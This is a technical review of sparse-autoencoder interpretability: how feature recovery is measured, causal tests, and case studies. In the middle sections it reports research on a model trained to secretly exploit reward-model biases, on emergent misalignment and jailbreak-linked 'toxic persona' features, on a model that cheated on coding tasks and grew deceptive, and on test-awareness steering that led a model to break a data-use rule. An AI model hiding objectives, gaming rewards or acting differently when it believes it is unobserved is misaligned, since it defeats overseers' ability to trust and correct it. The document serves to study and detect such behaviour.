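*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) presents a protocol that combines correction, replication and causal testing. It searches text classifiers for shortcuts, meaning superficial patterns that help a classifier guess the right label. GPT-4o, rather than an SAE, generates the candidates. It reads examples without their labels and writes each candidate as a short line of code that checks a text for a pattern, such as whether it contains "never".

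Their main data set was MNLI, in which each example is a pair of sentences. The label shows whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. From 5,000 examples, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava then took these steps:

1. **Discovery:** On 70% of the examples, they tested every pattern against each of the three labels, making 516 tests, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%. The largest p-value to pass was 0.00399, which implies that at least 42 tests passed. Bonferroni would have required a p-value below 0.0001.
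2. **Replication:** They repeated the tests on the other 30% and kept patterns that were still significant and raised the odds of the label by at least half. They then merged patterns that tended to occur together and kept the ten with the highest scores for strength, coverage and precision.
3. **Causal testing:** GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checked the label. A pattern passed if removing it significantly lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average.

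Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT, a small language model trained for this task, and six passed for RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining. The first two steps used only the text and labels, so they could not have caused the differences between the two classifiers.

The pattern with the strongest association failed the test for both classifiers. In this pattern, the first sentence has a word like "always" and the second has a word like "never", which multiplies the odds of a contradiction by about 10. The result is better described as inconclusive than as evidence that the classifiers don't use the pattern. Removing it lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that passed on BERT. It had only 27 usable rewrites, and Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting the effect. They nevertheless take the failure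 as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses the pattern.

The sentiment experiments are more convincing. For movie reviews, the protocol found lists of words such as "excellent" and "terrible" that survived correction and replication and raised the odds of the matching label about fivefold on average. Ravuru and Srivastava had enough examples to test 13 of these patterns on BERT. None passed, and removing them changed the probability by less than one percentage point on average. Some of these reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Enkhbayar also used, so strong and repeatable associations with its labels can exist without a measurable effect on a classifier.

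A pattern can pass in UNMASK even if the rewrite that removes it has no larger effect than a rewrite that leaves it in place. Rewriting a sentence changes more than the target pattern, and when several patterns occurred together, GPT-4o removed them all at once. The near-zero effects on sentiment suggest that rewriting doesn't always shift a classifier's predictions, but those results aren't a matched control for the MNLI patterns. A search of SAE latents could keep the discovery and replication steps but ablate latents instead of rewriting sentences, because researchers can compare ablations directly with null edits of the same size.

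## How many candidates survive, and why so few

Correcting for multiple testing limits the false findings on a list, but it doesn't estimate how many real features a search will find. The percentages from earlier sections don't estimate this either, and we can't rank or average them, because each has a different denominator and comes from a different test. In the Pythia ablation study, 45% of the testable latents passed. Two Llama SAEs with different seeds shared 30% of their latents. In Enkhbayar's knockoff analysis, 25% of the latents examined were selected.

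A hit rate is the share of a stated set of candidates that passes a stated test. People use the term for at least three quantities:

- The recovery rate is the same thing as recall, the share of true features that some latent matches.
- The causal pass rate is the share of matched latents that have the expected effect when researchers remove or amplify them.
- The search success rate is the share of whole investigations that reach the right answer.

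An SAE can have a high causal pass rate and a low recovery rate. For example, if it finds 50 of a network's 10,000 features and all 50 latents work as labeled, its causal pass rate is 100% and its recovery rate is 0.5%.

### Recovering planted features

In their synthetic experiment, Korznikov and colleagues configured the SAEs using two numbers that nobody knows for a real network. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, the number of planted features, and a target of 20 active latents, the average number of features present in a sample. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction.

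In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. (A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, using larger and larger portions of its dictionary, which encourages it to put general concepts in the first portion.)

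The recovered features were almost all frequent ones, and a short calculation shows why ignoring the rest costs so little. The researchers spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$, so the rarer half of the features lies below $10^{-3.35}$. Its share of all firings is

$$\frac{10^{-3.35} - 10^{-5.5}}{10^{-1.2} - 10^{-5.5}} \approx 0.7\%$$

An SAE could leave out 1,600 of the 3,200 features and miss less than 1% of the activity it has to reconstruct. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings.

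Frequency can't be the whole explanation. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the activations contained enough information to identify the directions. The other three designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every sample leaves training less room to settle on a different decomposition.

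The ranking of designs also depends on the planted data. Matryoshka SAEs did badly here, but they had the best latents in *SynthSAEBench*, where many features form hierarchies, such as animal, dog and golden retriever. *SynthSAEBench* recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents for its 16,384 features, because it says real SAEs have fewer latents than there are features to find. At most a quarter of the features can then have a latent of their own. One of the benchmark's recovery scores averages only over matched pairs, so an SAE could get a perfect score while missing three quarters of the features, though no design scored perfectly.

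*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) used a stricter standard and reported no full recovery in 200 training runs. Full recovery required every planted feature to have its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. Each run used a plain ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and 256 features planted in 64 dimensions. The criterion is harsh, because an SAE with an independent 99% chance of finding each feature would find all 256 only about 8% of the time.

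The counts for single features were low too. Across ten settings, the average share of features with a match ranged from zero to 3.6%, despite nearly perfect reconstruction. In one setting, about 123 of the 256 latents were active on a typical sample with only eight features. Training for twice as long barely changed the result in the one setting where Plascencia tried it. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method also produced no full recovery, although a third of those SAEs had only 128 latents and could not have succeeded.

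A much smaller experiment did reach full recovery. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit, Mohamed Abdessalem Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22. A TopK SAE with four active latents recovered all 22.

| Planted features | Typically active at once | SAE | Cosine required | Features recovered |
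|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 in 100 dimensions, equally frequent | 20 | TopK | 0.8 | 99.9% |
| The same | 20 | BatchTopK | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| 3,200 in 100 dimensions, unequally frequent | 20 | TopK | 0.8 | 43% |
| The same | 20 | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 0.8 | 7–9% |
| 256 in 64 dimensions | 4–8 | ReLU with L1 | 0.95 | 0–3.6% |
| 22 in 8 dimensions | 1 | TopK, 4 active | 0.90 | 100% |
| The same | 1 | TopK, 13 active | 0.90 | 11% |

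With results this far apart, there is no typical recovery rate that we could apply to a language model.

### Matches that have no effect

Bal mainly asked whether a latent that matches a feature's direction also affects the network's output for that feature. He compared the SAE with four active latents to a deliberately worse one with 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent with the closest direction, gave the network inputs containing only that feature, and removed the latent. Bal then compared the drop in the network's output for that feature with the average change in its outputs for the other features.

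In the good SAE, 20 of the 22 latents fired on their feature, and the median latent changed the intended output 169 times as much as the other outputs. In the worse SAE, removing 17 of the 22 latents had no effect because they did not fire on any of 500 samples containing the feature.

The paper's abstract seems to be wrong in describing the 17 as features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90. SAEs with 13 active latents recovered only about 11% of the features at that threshold, and the text identifies just one of the 17 as passing it. Most of the others were only the closest latents available.

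Bal then retrained both SAEs with stricter numerical settings. This time 18 of the 22 features passed the threshold in the worse SAE, and 3 of those 18 had inert latents. The good SAE again had 22 matches, 2 of them inert. Among latents that matched above the threshold, 9–17% were therefore inert, rather than 77%. The worse SAE's recovery rose from 11% to 82%, far more than the variation between the three original training runs, so its results need independent replication.

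The five inert matches in the retrained SAEs had the same cause. The toy network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine of −0.9998. The matching rule ignored the sign of the cosine, so latent 78 was the closest match for both features, and a nearly perfect one. But latent 78 fired on every sample with feature 1 and on none with feature 8.

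Removing latent 78 could not affect feature 8. But when Bal pushed the activation backward along the latent's direction, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed. Bal therefore distinguishes "read-inert" latents, which ablation misses, from "write-inert" latents, which do not work for steering. All five cases were read-inert but worked for steering.

A latent that never fires can't be used to monitor a feature, even if its direction is good for steering. But the five cases may be due more to the matching rule than to SAEs themselves. A latent's activation is never negative, so the backward push gives latent 78 a value it could never take in normal use. If Bal had required a positive cosine, none of the five would have counted as a match, and neither retrained SAE would have had any inert matches. A blind search is also unlikely to have this problem, because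 it starts from latents that fire.

Bal then audited a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts from fields as different as law and beekeeping. For each concept, Bal took eight prompts about it and eight that were not, and used the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. Only 7 of the 83 directions had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.5, a threshold Bal had lowered from 0.90. One of the 7 latents never fired on its concept.

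Six latents fired, which is 86% of the 7 matches but only 7% of the 83 concepts. Neither figure is precise, and the 95% confidence interval for the inert share is from below 1% to about 58%. Firing is also a weak test. Across the 7 matches, the median latent changed its own concept's output only 1.6 times as much as the outputs for other concepts, compared with 134 times in the retrained toy SAE.

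GPT-2's SAE may still have latents for the 76 concepts without a match. Sixteen prompts give only a rough estimate of a direction. A single latent was also the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so the estimated directions may have shared something unrelated to their subjects.

### Investigations that reach the right answer

Even a dictionary of real features is of limited use if investigators can't get from its latents to the explanation they need. To measure how often whole investigations succeed, Anthropic planted a hidden motive in a language model and asked an automated auditor to find it. The test accompanied a new method, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains for general readers. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, a second copy rebuilds it from the description, and training rewards the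 pair for accurate reconstruction.

The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a motive to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the models that grade answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it acquired this motive. The model's training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

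The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers gave it different combinations of tools: conversation with the target, search of the target's training data, an SAE and a natural language autoencoder. They trained both autoencoders on generic text without the invented documents. To win, the auditor had to establish that the target knew its odd habits were documented biases of reward models, rather than just list the habits.

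Auditors without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time when they had a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. Auditors with the SAE found latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for reward-model bias in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the SAE did not reliably help in any combination of tools.

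The auditor would have failed if none of the SAE's latents represented the concept it needed, even if all of them were real, so this result doesn't mean that fewer than 3% were real. Reward-model bias is presumably rare in generic text, so frequency bias is a plausible explanation. In earlier automated audits, an SAE helped auditors win only if its training data included the invented documents.

The natural language autoencoder also had an advantage in the comparison because it started as a copy of the audited model, and so already had some of what that model had learned from the invented documents. Its success also depended on the layer, since a version trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models. When the auditor could search only the pretraining documents, search alone did well and the autoencoder added nothing.

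*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* reports that three of four teams of human researchers won an earlier version of the game, in which Anthropic gave them a deliberately misaligned model. The teams used training data, SAEs and tests of the model's behavior. Their success rate was much higher than the automated one, but the two aren't comparable because the investigators, the time available and the access to data all differed.

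A success rate of 12–15% would be less useful than it sounds for finding an unplanted motive. If runs are independent, ten of them have a 72–80% chance of including at least one correct report. In this test, a grader who had the answer could identify that report. Without the answer, investigators would need a separate test to choose among ten reports, most of them wrong. Individual claims also need checking. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the explanations' claims about a text were right about 64% of the time for general topics but only 24% for specific quotes or numbers.

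### What lowers the true rate, and what lowers only the measured one

A low hit rate can mean that the SAE has failed to learn a feature or that researchers have failed to detect one it has learned. The five main causes differ in this respect:

| Cause | Effect on the true rate | Effect on the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency bias | Lowers it, because rare features get no latent | May not show in the pass rate, which leaves missing features out of its denominator |
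| Absorption | Lowers it, because latents mix a general feature with a specific one | Can hide the problem if the test looks only at directions |
| Splitting | Lowers it if the network uses the broad feature | Can lower it, or raise it by counting one feature several times |
| Wrong sparsity | Lowers it | Usually lowers it too |
| Insensitive test | None | Lowers it |

#### Absorption

Absorption happens when one feature implies another, as dates imply numbers. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent that fires on numerical quantities but may stop firing on dates once the SAE has a separate latent for dates.

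The sparsity rule encourages this. Suppose a network represents "number" and "date" as perpendicular directions **p** and **c** of length 1. An ordinary number produces the activation **p**, and a date produces **p** + **c**. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both to rebuild a date, with a total activation of 2. But it could instead replace the date latent with

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

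and rebuild every date exactly with that latent alone, at an activation of √2, or about 1.41. This is better under a limit on active latents and under an L1 penalty. The number latent then stays silent on dates.

Comparing only directions would give wrong results for both latents. The number latent has a cosine of 1 with **p**, so the number feature would count as recovered even though the latent does not fire on any date. The date latent has a cosine of only 0.71 with **c**, so the date feature would count as missing at a threshold of 0.8. Ablation would also be misleading, because removing the number latent would leave dates untouched, and removing the date latent would also remove the information that a date is a number.

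To measure absorption, researchers find the latent that best represents a concept and count the cases it misses but other latents pick up. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main latent for words starting with S misses 3 of 10 such words, and other latents pick up those three, so the absorption score is 30%.

However, absorption doesn't explain Plascencia's failures. In some settings, every feature belonged to a pair in which one never appeared without the other, yet no latent met the study's definition of a merged pair. For such a pair, the mathematically best dictionary does contain a merged direction like **d**. The trained SAEs ended up far from both that solution and the planted features.

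#### Splitting

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as one broad latent in a small SAE corresponding to several narrower latents in a larger SAE that together cover about the same inputs with little overlap. For example, a punctuation latent may split into latents for commas, periods and question marks. If the network's later layers respond to punctuation in general, the larger SAE has no latent for that feature.

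Splitting can also distort the measured survival rate even when no feature is lost. If researchers ablate only the comma latent but average the effect over all punctuation, the effect shrinks in proportion to the share of commas and may fall below the threshold. If they test each latent on its own tokens, all three may pass, and one network feature counts as three discoveries.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that broad features lost to splitting should return in larger SAEs. They prove that if a network's activations are sparse sums of fixed features, then good enough dictionaries recover more of those features as they grow, starting with the most frequent. They tested this on two text-embedding models (which turn a whole text into one vector), with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents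 had matches in all five larger sizes. For hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was highest in one of the two largest sizes. In some cases, recovery of the broad feature fell and then rose again as the SAEs grew.

If the theory is right, frequency bias and splitting occur partly because dictionaries are too small, and larger ones would raise the true rate. But the proof applies to dictionaries that come reasonably close to the best possible reconstruction with suitable sparsity. The synthetic experiments show that ordinary training may not find the right directions even when reconstruction is good. Finding a feature across dictionary sizes or seeds also doesn't establish that the network uses it.

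#### Wrong sparsity

Too many active latents bring back the ambiguity that sparsity is meant to remove, and Bal's toy experiment shows how sharply recovery can then fall. These are averages over three training runs of a TopK SAE:

| Active latents | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The typical sample contained only one or two active features. Reconstruction error kept falling as recovery got worse, so a researcher who chose the setting with the lowest error would have chosen the worst dictionary. SAEs with an L1 penalty followed the same pattern, with recovery falling from 77% at about 4 active latents to 15% at about 15. The later retraining is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a language model, so researchers can't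 choose the setting to match that number.

#### Insensitive tests

A bad test lowers the number of features that researchers confirm without changing the dictionary. For instance, Bal's first steering code always pushed the activation forward along a latent's direction. When a latent pointed the opposite way from its feature, this pushed the output below zero, and the toy network's final step set it to zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero. Correcting the sign made the effect appear.

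The relationship between the true and measured pass rates is simple. Let π be the share of candidates that have a real effect, *s* the test's power and α its false-positive rate. The expected pass rate is

$$\text{pass rate} = \pi s + (1 - \pi)\alpha \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{\text{pass rate} - \alpha}{s - \alpha}$$

If half the candidates are real, a test with 60% power and a 2% false-positive rate will pass 31% of them. Matched null controls give an estimate of the false-positive rate, but positive controls may overstate the power, as they may have done in the Pythia study. With the same pass rate and false-positive rate, about a third of the candidates would be real if the power were 90%, and about three quarters if it were 40%.

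## Complete searches, from candidates to verdict

A pass rate depends on how researchers picked the candidates and on every test before the last one, so this section follows some searches from start to finish. The main examples are a physics network, a chatbot that fine-tuning had turned malicious, and a method for finding patterns in text.

### Event quality in a neutrino network

IceCube detects neutrinos with light sensors buried in the Antarctic ice. In the August 2026 study *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues examined PolarBERT, a network that estimates which direction a neutrino came from using the pulses of light from one event. PolarBERT compresses each event into 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head makes the estimate from those numbers alone. This makes ablation easier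 to interpret than in a language model, because information can't reach the output by another route.

The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the 256 numbers, with an average of 16 latents active per event. They chose its settings by reconstruction and sparsity alone. Replacing the 256 numbers with the SAE's reconstruction changed the predicted direction by an average of 0.65°, compared with 56° when they used the average activation. So the SAE lost very little of the information that the direction head uses.

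They also divided a million simulated events into five separate sets: 75% for training the SAE, 10% for checking its reconstructions, 7% for finding candidates, 6% for validating them and 2% for running interventions.

#### From 1,024 latents to three

Some IceCube pulses carry an "auxiliary" flag, which means the detector did not record them in full and they are more likely to be noise. The researchers called an event clean if less than 5% of its pulses and less than 5% of its charge were auxiliary. They ranked latents by how well each separated clean events from events made up mostly of auxiliary pulses. The score was AUROC, the probability that a latent is more active on a random event of one kind than on a random event of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a primary candidate needed at least 0.75.

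Clean events also tend to be brighter, so a latent could score well by tracking brightness. To check this, the researchers compared clean and noisy events that were similar in pulse count, total charge, number of non-auxiliary pulses and direction. These are some of the results from the discovery data:

| Latent | Kind of event | AUROC | Enrichment in its top 1% of activations | Lowest AUROC after matching | Verdict |
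|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Clean | 0.913 | 15.4 | 0.818 | Accepted |
| 1006 | Clean | 0.698 | 14.9 | 0.699 | Accepted as secondary |
| 946 | Clean | 0.601 | 15.2 | 0.510 | Rejected |
| 973 | Clean | 0.561 | 2.1 | 0.561 | Not a valid concept |
| 195 | Auxiliary | 0.832 | 7.1 | 0.827 | Accepted |
| 261 | Auxiliary | 0.661 | 19.0 | 0.642 | Rejected |

Ranking by enrichment would have put latent 261 first and latent 195 near the bottom. Latent 946 had almost the same enrichment as latent 640 but separated matched events no better than chance.

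The researchers list 13 leading latents for the two kinds of event. Three became validated read-outs, meaning that they reliably track a named property. On new events, latent 640 scored 0.911, and 0.787 in the strictest matched comparison. Latent 195 scored 0.840 and 0.854, but its test was easier because the researchers couldn't match clean and noisy events on the number of non-auxiliary pulses, where the two groups hardly overlap.

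The AUROC threshold also favors broad latents. If a latent fires on a share *a* of the clean events and never on the noisy ones, its AUROC is

$$a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

so it has to fire on at least half of the clean events to reach 0.75. A perfect detector for one uncommon type of clean event would fail.

These features are unplanted, but the researchers had named event quality before they ranked the latents. They came closer to a blind search when they looked for any latent whose activity varied with the direction of the event. Of the 91 latents active enough to test for horizontal direction, 61 varied with it, and the activity of 207 latents rose or fell steadily with the vertical angle. None of these latents passed the matched comparisons, and the researchers suspect the horizontal pattern reflects an uneven sample of events.

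#### Two heads, opposite results

A latent counted as causal for the direction head only if removing it raised the error by at least 0.05°. The increase also had to be at least two standard deviations above the average for 20 control latents with similar firing rates, and specific to the right kind of event.

No validated latent passed. Removing latent 640 raised the error by 0.034°, while removing the controls typically raised it by 0.024°. In case the network spread event quality over many latents, the researchers also removed a group of 194 latents that became less active as the share of auxiliary pulses rose. This lowered the error by 0.02°, whereas removing matched sets of the same size typically raised it by several degrees. Writing the values from clean events into noisy ones, or the reverse, made no difference.

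Latent 973, which had failed validation, was far more important. Its average activity rises with brightness, but it doesn't reliably separate bright events from dim ones. Removing it raised the error by 15.0° on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim ones, and increasing its activity also made predictions worse. The direction head seems to depend on this latent staying near its normal value but doesn't use it as a measure of brightness. It's hard to judge how unusual this effect is, because latent 973 fires on 41% of events and the control pools generally excluded latents that fire on more than 30%.

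The team also tried finding latents by their effect first and naming them afterward. They trained four more SAEs to preserve the direction head's output, two of them on that goal alone, and found 39 latents in total whose removal affected the head. None of the 39 passed validation for any physical concept.

To check that their tests could detect a head that does use event quality, the researchers trained an "uncertainty head" on the same 256 numbers to predict the error of the direction estimate, which should depend on event quality. The head predicts log(1 + error in degrees), and removing latent 640 raised that prediction by 0.31, well beyond the matched controls. An increase of that size would raise a predicted error of 20° to about 27.6°.

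The uncertainty head is a good positive control because the same edit to the same latent had a clear effect on a head whose task needs event quality. This makes the null result for the direction head much more convincing. But the researchers built the uncertainty head specifically for that task, so its success doesn't show that PolarBERT was already using latent 640 for anything.

Results varied across four SAEs with different seeds. Removing the counterpart of latent 640 shifted the uncertainty head's output by 0.19 to 0.61 in all four, and the counterpart passed every matched comparison in three. Latent 195 was less stable. Removing it shifted the prediction by −0.059 in the main SAE, but by only −0.011 and −0.015 in two others, both smaller than the 0.02 minimum. The fourth SAE had no counterpart.

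| Stage | Latents remaining |
|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 1,024 |
| Leading latents for clean or auxiliary events | 13 |
| Validated | 3 |
| Causal for the direction head | 0 |
| Causal for the uncertainty head when removed alone | 2 (640 and 195) |

The researchers tested the third validated latent, 1006, on the uncertainty head only together with latent 640. The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that PolarBERT represents event quality in a form that an SAE can find repeatedly, and that the direction head does not measurably use it.

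### Persona features in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same result with bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, then used an SAE to look for the cause (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

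The experimenters had induced the bad behavior but hadn't inserted a feature for it. The fine-tuning data contained only questions and wrong or insecure answers, and the SAE was trained on the original base model's middle-layer activations on pretraining text. The SAE had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active on each token.

The researchers ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose during fine-tuning. They measured this on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and averaged it over nine misaligned models. The search then narrowed in three steps:

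| Step | Selection rule | Latents remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Largest average rise in activation | 1,000 |
| Steering at a fixed strength | Largest rise in misaligned answers from the original GPT-4o | 40 |
| Steering at an adjusted strength | The same, at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent | 10 |

The fixed strength was 0.4 times the typical size of an activation at that layer. For the 40 remaining latents, the researchers tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75.

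Each latent's number is its place in the first ranking, which ordered latents by how much their activity rose. The ten finalists were numbers 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. None of the top nine latents reached the final list, and a search limited to the top 100 would have missed six of the ten finalists. Ranking by difference helped narrow millions of latents to a thousand, but it did little to predict which of those would steer best.

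The strongest of the ten was latent 10, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text, it activates most on quotes from morally questionable characters. It also activates on jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a character without limits. Its peak activation separated these role-play jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Most of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, satire or fiction. Several of the sarcasm latents have similar decoder directions, so the ten aren't all independent discoveries.

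#### Steering in both directions

Adding latent 10's direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers in the style of a cartoon villain. Subtracting the direction from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Subtraction is the fairer test because the researchers had selected the latents by the effects of adding them.

Both results are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers used the same 44 questions to rank the latents, choose the finalists, set the strengths and report the scores. They also used a set of 179 prompts, including some of the original 44, to compare the kinds of bad behavior that each latent produced. Latent 10 led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while latent 31, for sarcasm and satire, increased factual errors. No single latent reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model, so the toxic persona can't be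 the whole explanation.

A different test helps explain why fine-tuning would activate latent 10. When the researchers steered the original model with the latent, its loss on the training answers fell for every set of incorrect advice and rose for almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning lowers this loss, so activating the latent would be one way for the model to fit the incorrect answers.

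#### The controls the study had

For each kind of bad advice, the researchers also fine-tuned a model on good advice in the same subject. The change in latent 10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the rise. The latent's activation also stayed fairly low in models fine-tuned on answers written by people, even though some of these models had become incoherent and occasionally gave harmful answers.

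Those comparisons test whether the latent's activity is connected with misalignment, but they don't test the steering. Testing the steering would require putting random directions or randomly chosen latents through the same procedure, and the search has no such step. The limit on incoherence helps, since it stops the researchers from choosing a strength that just makes the model incoherent. The first sweep also steered 1,000 latents at the same strength, which would have shown whether steering at that strength usually causes misalignment.

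But that doesn't replace a null control that goes through the same selection as the candidates. To build one, researchers could take 1,000 random latents, steer with each one, keep the best 40, adjust their steering strengths, and compare the best 10 with the original finalists.

Random directions would be especially useful as controls for the suppression results, because emergent misalignment is fragile. Wang and colleagues found that 35 small steps of training on secure code were enough to realign a model trained on insecure code. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.5%. If unrelated training can remove the behavior, steering in an unrelated direction might weaken it too.

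*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026) identifies a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists and requires a random control with the same number of dimensions. Its results concern a subspace rather than individual SAE latents, so they can't supply the missing control for latent 10.

Another follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), improves the ranking by comparing a model trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice on the same subject. Suppose a latent for medical vocabulary rises by 3 in both models, while a persona latent rises by 2 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Comparing each model with the original would rank the vocabulary latent higher, but comparing the two fine-tuned models ranks the persona latent higher, with a difference of 1.9 versus 0 for vocabulary.

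#### Without the test questions

The main search had a big advantage because Wang and colleagues already knew what the misbehavior looked like and had questions that would bring it out. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data. Latent 10 ranked 58th, and latents 31, 55 and 89 ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Eight of the ten finalists were still in the top 1,000.

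This is encouraging for blind searches, since someone reading the top 100 labels might well have noticed a toxic character and three kinds of sarcasm. But the fine-tuning data had a narrow and obvious defect. The steering stage also needed a measure of misalignment, and the researchers say they don't know how an unsupervised version would perform.

Latent 10 is useful as a warning sign, even if its exact causal role remains uncertain, because its activation could sometimes rise before the test questions revealed a problem. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still had a misalignment score of zero. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the same questions but had become more deceptive in other tests.

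### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used a similar method on a model it was about to release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the finished model with an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The SAE had over a million latents, judging by their index numbers. On four sets of scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, a latent labeled "Fake or suspicious content" was among the five whose activity had risen most.

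The researchers picked out this latent and three others, for fictional content, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety. They suspected that these latents helped the model recognize artificial tests. They chose them partly by what the labels seemed to mean. The same top-ten lists also included latents for colons in data files, and three of the four lists included a latent for sexual role-play.

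When the researchers steered against latents and other directions related to test awareness, misconduct became more common in some evaluations, but its rate never exceeded those of two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. In one scenario, the normal model refused to train on user data marked "DO NOT USE", while the steered model used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. The automated audits included control settings as well as steered ones.

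Anthropic also checked whether the four latents' activity predicted misconduct without steering, using ten responses from the earlier snapshot to each of 100 scenarios. Among responses that didn't mention being tested, it did so only slightly better than chance. The steering results show that these directions can change the model's behavior, but the latents explain little of how that behavior varies without steering.

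### Hypotheses about text

An SAE can also help with questions that have nothing to do with how a network works. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, wanted to find properties of a text that predict some outcome, such as which headlines get more clicks. Their method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps:

1. An SAE learns to rebuild the vectors that an embedding model produces for the texts.
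2. A statistical model selects the latents that best predict the outcome.
3. A language model writes a description of each selected latent, which serves as a hypothesis.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) explains that the second step can use LASSO, a regression with an L1 penalty, to select a fixed number of latents. That number is a setting, so we can't treat it as a survival rate, as we can the count of three validated latents in PolarBERT.

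Steering would be beside the point here, because the embedding model had no part in people's decisions to click. The relevant test is whether the description predicts the outcome in texts that played no part in the search. One way to do this is to have a language model mark which new texts fit each description and then fit

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j c_j + \varepsilon$$

where *y* is the outcome and $c_j$ is 1 if a text fits description *j* and 0 otherwise. Suppose a latent fires on headlines with question marks, but the language model describes it as "expresses curiosity". The latent might predict clicks very well, yet the description could still fail on new headlines. For a claim about headlines, that is the right result, because the description is the claim.

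Movva and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data sets with known answers, which serve as a positive control. Its F1 score for recovering the right hypotheses was at least 0.06 higher than those of the comparison methods. On real data, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings and needed 10 to 100 times less computing power than recent methods based on language models. They report new findings about headlines and how speeches in the US Congress differ by party.

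Twice as many significant findings is a good result when comparing methods, but it doesn't show what share of the findings is false. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) addresses this by combining the search with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses. It can also use an SAE already trained on other text, so that the full list of possible hypotheses is fixed before anyone looks at the outcome.

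Confounding is the other main risk. If one party talks about farming more than the other, a latent for rural vocabulary will predict party even if members of both parties use the same words when they discuss farms. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* controls for variables such as the subject of a speech when it selects latents, which serves the same purpose as matching neutrino events on brightness.

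### The studies against the tests

A dash means that the study's main procedure has no such test.

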